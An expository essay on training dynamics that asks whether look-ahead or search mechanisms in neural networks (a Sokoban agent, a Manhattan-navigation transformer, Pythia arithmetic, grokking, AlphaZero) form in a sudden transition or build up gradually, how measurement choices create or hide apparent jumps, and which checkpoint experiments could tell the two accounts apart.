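Tests on a network's checkpoints should show roughly when a search mechanism formed if it formed in a transition, but if it built up gradually from rules that were already useful, no single checkpoint will be the point where it began.

Nobody seems to have published a study that tracks look-ahead in Leela or planning in a language model across training checkpoints. The closest evidence comes from the arithmetic, Manhattan and Sokoban networks.

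### Three training records

Nikankin and colleagues examined 13 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, one every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. For each neuron that followed a rule in the finished model, they checked whether it already followed the same rule earlier. The share of neurons that did so rose gradually, and these neurons accounted on average for 79 per cent of what all the rule-following neurons contributed at each checkpoint. The other rules slowly lost influence. Switching off the relevant neurons ruined accuracy at every checkpoint, so the rules don't seem to have replaced a different method during this period.

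The analysis can't show how the rules began. It starts at step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, so it leaves out the first 16 per cent of training, when the model learned to calculate. Even after that, each neuron could have acquired its rule within a few hundred steps while the average over thousands of neurons rose smoothly. Pythia's developers published a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps, so researchers could study much of the omitted period.

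Beckmann and colleagues have a record that starts almost at the beginning. They trained one of the smaller random-walk networks for 300,000 steps and measured it at 12 checkpoints, including these six:

| Step | Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | Compass error | Intersections located at least 90% of the time | Long rides with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 77.7° | 0.4% | 1.8% |
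| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 95.0% |

By step 1,500, the network could identify most legal moves and estimate direction fairly well, but it could reliably locate the taxi at fewer than one in ten intersections. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that it first groups intersections that allow the same moves, then learns to distinguish the intersections within each group. Consistent with this, the average angle between an intersection's direction in the residual stream and its nearest neighbour's grew from 11.9 degrees at step 200 to 25.1 at step 1,500 and 46.4 at the end of training.

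The network also learned to represent its position before it learned to use it fully. At step 45,000, editing the represented position usually redirected the next move at 66.7 per cent of the intersections tested, compared with 88.1 per cent at the end of training.

These results come from one run, and the researchers chose which layers to measure by looking at the finished network. The gap between legal moves and localization may be somewhat exaggerated, because the legal-move score uses activity averaged over many rides, which cancels out noise, while the localization score uses single moments. Nobody has shown that this network searches, so the run is evidence about how the parts of a navigation system develop and only indirect evidence about search.

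The most relevant evidence comes from an agent trained to play Sokoban. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes to decode the agent's plan and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when made to wait five steps before acting. The agent gained more from waiting at checkpoints where the probes decoded its plan more accurately, and it gained reliably only once the plan representations were well formed. These representations developed mostly early in training, though they were still slightly weaker after 50 million steps than at the end.

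They also measured how much the agent's plan improved while it waited. This improvement appeared early in training too, and the checkpoints that showed it were the ones that solved extra levels.

We would expect this correlation if the agent used the waiting time to plan, but growing skill could produce part of it by itself. The probes predict the agent's own later behaviour, and a poor player is probably more erratic and so harder to predict. Bush and colleagues edited the plans only in the finished agent and did not trace when the weights that extend, block and select paths developed. Their results place the start of planning-like behaviour early in training but don't show whether its parts developed at the same time.

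For language models, the available studies compare finished models of different sizes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion weights consistently succeeded. With five sizes, it is hard to tell whether the ability appears suddenly or improves steeply as models get larger, and the comparison doesn't show how any one model acquired it.

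*Where's the Plan?* (2026) concludes that even when probes can easily read a future word from a language model's activity, patching that activity does not generally change the output. Similarly, a probe might find a plan in a Sokoban agent's training checkpoint before the agent uses it.

### Gradual progress behind a sudden change

The best-known sudden change in training is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later, and quite abruptly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that added two numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, 100 + 50 is 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It had memorized those pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it did badly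 on the others until about pass 9,400. By pass 14,000 it had almost mastered the others too.

The finished network used a method like the Clock algorithm, with only a few clock hands. This let the researchers separate the general method from the memorized answers. When they kept only the signals from those hands, performance began to improve long before the whole network improved on new pairs. When they removed those signals, performance on the training pairs got steadily worse over the same period, so the network was increasingly relying on the general method even for answers it had memorized. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers that had been interfering.

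A search mechanism could develop the same way, growing for a long time while older rules still determined the output. Leela's late layers override look-ahead in some positions, and further training could change that balance quickly. Someone who tracked only the network's behaviour would then conclude that the search mechanism developed much later than it did. However, grokking depends on repeated training on a small set of examples with a penalty such as weight decay, and it disappears when there is enough data. Grokking shows that gradual growth can produce a sudden change in behaviour, but not that such a change is likely in a network that rarely sees the same problem twice.

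AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search and learns chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes for human chess concepts at many checkpoints and layers of the network. They found that many of the concepts became readable during a fairly short period early in training. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared the play of successive versions. In his account, the network learned the relative value of the pieces first, then king safety, and then which attacks would succeed.

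Most of these concepts describe the current position, and programmers wrote AlphaZero's search by hand. The study therefore shows the order in which a network learns concepts that look-ahead could use, but not when look-ahead begins.

### How a measure can create or hide a jump

Suppose that a plan succeeds only if ten rules all work, and that each works independently with probability p. The plan then succeeds with probability p¹⁰:

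| Reliability of each rule (p) | Rules that work, on average | Plans that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

If p rises steadily during training, the solve rate stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, although no new mechanism has formed. The number of working rules grows at a constant rate throughout.

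Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this explains many reports of abilities that are absent in small language models and suddenly present in large ones. An answer of ten tokens is like a plan with ten rules, because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, its improvement looked gradual rather than sudden. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. By choosing harsh measures, they also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

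The Manhattan run shows the same effect during training. The share of long rides without an illegal move rose from 3.3 per cent at step 1,500 to 48.5 per cent at step 10,000 and 87.0 per cent at step 45,000. If every ride had 60 moves and mistakes were independent, the share of legal moves would have been 94.5, 98.8 and 99.8 per cent at those steps. Real rides vary in length and their mistakes are not independent, but an improvement of about five percentage points per move is enough to take the model from failing on almost every long ride to succeeding on most of them.

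When an ability seems to appear also depends on the threshold chosen. At step 3,000, the network located the taxi correctly at least half the time at 80.4 per cent of intersections, but at least nine times in ten at only 21.8 per cent. Localization therefore seems to follow soon after legal moves under the first threshold, but much later under the second. The scale of a graph can also affect how sudden a change looks. The legal-move score rose from 2.5 to 86.8 per cent between steps 200 and 1,500, which is less than half a per cent of the 300,000-step run. That rise looks vertical on a linear step axis but gradual on a logarithmic one.

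A poor measure may indicate an ability that the network lacks. The compression score tests whether a network treats two routes to the same place alike. At step 200 the score was 0.404, although only 1.8 per cent of long rides avoided illegal moves. The network scored well because it accepted the same wrong continuations after both routes. The score fell to zero by step 1,500 and ended at 0.484.

Some sudden changes may still be real. In the grokking experiment, the loss on new pairs also fell sharply, even though loss gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out emergent abilities in language models. In Sokoban, a plan with nine good pushes and one into a corner fails, so a jump in the solve rate matters in practice even if each rule improved gradually.

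Averages can make the opposite mistake and hide real jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn indivisible units of knowledge or skill, starting with the ones they need most often. In a simplified version, suppose that each problem needs one unit, and that unit k is the one needed for this share of problems:

1 / (k × (k + 1))

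The first unit solves half of all problems, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. After n units, the share of problems still unsolved is

1 / (n + 1)

which is 9 per cent after ten units and 1 per cent after 99. Every unit arrives all at once, but the curve soon looks smooth. If search were the fiftieth unit, its arrival would reduce the failure rate from 2.00 to 1.96 per cent, and nobody watching the average would notice.

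Michaud and colleagues found that small networks trained on many artificial tasks together learned individual tasks abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The idea that the knowledge of large language models also divides into units learned this way is still a hypothesis. Pythia accumulates arithmetic rules steadily, but individual neurons could still change suddenly, and researchers would need separate curves for those neurons to find out.

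### The case for a sudden start

Local rules can add up to search if they have a shared state, repetition and selection, but each of these may help little without the others. For example, rules that extend paths across a board are of little use unless something selects among the paths, and selection has no effect until there are paths to choose from. Training strengthens only what already helps at least a little, so all three may stay weak for a long time.

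*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews results that make this argument more precise. Some of the clearest come from deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one set of weights after another. Under certain assumptions, researchers can exactly solve the equations that describe how these networks train. The networks learn the components of a task in sequence, often with sharp transitions.

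The smallest example has two weights, a and b, whose product should be 1. If training reduces ½(1 − ab)² by continuous small steps, the weights change at these rates:

rate of change of a = b × (1 − ab)

rate of change of b = a × (1 − ab)

When two weights must multiply to 1, each grows at a speed proportional to the other, so both grow slowly while they are tiny. If both start at 0.001, their product takes 5.8 units of training time to reach 0.1, but only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. With three weights, the product takes about 1,000 units to reach 0.1 and still only about 2 more to reach 0.9, so the rise would look like a step on a graph of the whole run.

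This agrees with the review's findings that smaller starting weights and greater depth strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time. The exact solutions depend on simplified data and carefully chosen starting weights, and Simon and colleagues say that no unified theory yet covers networks with nonlinear steps. A real search mechanism also has many more than three parts, some of which may be useful on their own.

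Even in this example, the mechanism does not appear at a single moment. The same two equations hold throughout training, and the product of the two weights grows from a millionth to a tenth during the apparent pause, so a sensitive enough measurement would show steady progress.

### The case for gradual accumulation

The wait is long only if both weights start small. If a is already 0.5 because the network uses it for something else, and b still starts at 0.001, the product reaches 0.1 after only 0.4 units of time. So whether search starts suddenly depends largely on whether its parts are useful before the mechanism is complete.

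In Sokoban, each part of a search procedure would probably earn the agent some reward before the other parts develop. Marking a push next to a target helps the agent finish when a box is one square away. Extending the mark by a square helps with boxes two squares away, and stopping it at walls prevents useless pushes. Choosing between marks becomes useful once two of them point in different directions. Nobody has checked whether the agent learned these parts in this order. In the Manhattan run, the model improved at legal moves and direction before it improved at locating the taxi precisely, and both help it predict the next turn even when the taxi's position is uncertain.

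The Sokoban network's signal fades as it travels along a path, which suggests another way for search to grow. Suppose a kernel passes on a fraction w of the signal from each square to the next, and a plan can guide the agent only while the signal is at least a tenth of its original strength. After d squares, the signal has w to the power d of its original strength, so the plan reaches 3 squares if w is 0.5, 10 if 0.8, 21 if 0.9 and 44 if 0.95. Training could extend the plan's reach by gradually strengthening this one kernel, without adding any new part. But a level that needs a path of 20 squares would go from unsolved to solved suddenly, when w passed 0.89.

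A transformer that needs a separate copy of the rule in each layer might develop less evenly, since each new copy would extend its reach by a definite amount. Progress can also be sudden when a network acquires the one part it lacks, as when the tree-exploring network learned to move back up. It had already learned the other parts because they were useful on simple trees.

On present evidence, search seems more likely to build up gradually where partial skills earn rewards or improve predictions, as they do in Sokoban and the Manhattan network. A sudden start is more plausible where partial skills bring no benefit until the solution is complete. None of the three training records shows a search mechanism appearing in a single transition. However, only the Sokoban network shows good evidence of search, and its training record includes no separate measurements of the mechanism's parts.

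### A vague boundary with clear cases

If search develops gradually, no checkpoint is the first to search. In the fading-signal example, a network with w at 0.5 plans three squares ahead, which a short list of local rules could match. A network with w at 0.95 can find 44-square routes around unfamiliar walls, but no value of w between the two marks the start of search.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the obvious first push traps a box at the entrance to a corridor, making the level unsolvable. Their finished agent solved none of these levels without waiting steps, but solved the vast majority when given several. An early checkpoint that failed these levels no matter how long it waited would clearly differ from the finished agent, even if the checkpoints between them were hard to classify.

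"Search" is too vague a term for researchers to date its appearance exactly, but they can still give an interval. They could choose a set of problems and a pass mark in advance, then report the last checkpoint that clearly fails and the first that clearly passes. It would be reasonable to call the change a transition if the interval covered half a per cent of training, but not if it covered 40 per cent. The interval could differ for short and long routes, so any claim about when search appears needs to specify the problems used.

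### Tests that could separate the two accounts

The corridor levels could provide one test. In another set of these levels, the finished agent could solve at least half of those with corridors of length 2 without waiting, but reaching that rate took two waiting steps at length 10 and three at length 14. Researchers could repeat this test at every checkpoint, with ample waiting time. If search accumulates, short corridors should become solvable before longer ones, whereas all lengths should become solvable at about the same time if a complete mechanism forms in a transition.

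Researchers could also ablate each part of the search at each checkpoint. If removing the path-extending weights hurt performance on easy levels long before the agent could choose between two routes, those weights would have been useful before the search was complete, as the gradual account predicts. Evidence would favour a sudden start if removing any one part made no difference until all of them were present, but ruined performance after that.

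Copying part of a later checkpoint into an earlier one would be a stronger test. If the earlier network could search after receiving only the later selection weights, then selection was the only part it lacked. A failure would be weak evidence, because the copied weights might not work with the rest of the earlier network.

All of these tests need closely spaced checkpoints from the start of training, separate curves for individual levels, and several runs. If a sudden change comes at a different time in each run, averaging the runs will smooth it out unless researchers first align them by when the change occurred.

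To separate search from general skill, researchers could train a second agent only on levels that the straight-line rule can solve. Its plans should also become easier to read as it improves, because its behaviour would become more predictable. But if the link that Bush and colleagues found reflects search, this agent should gain much less from waiting.
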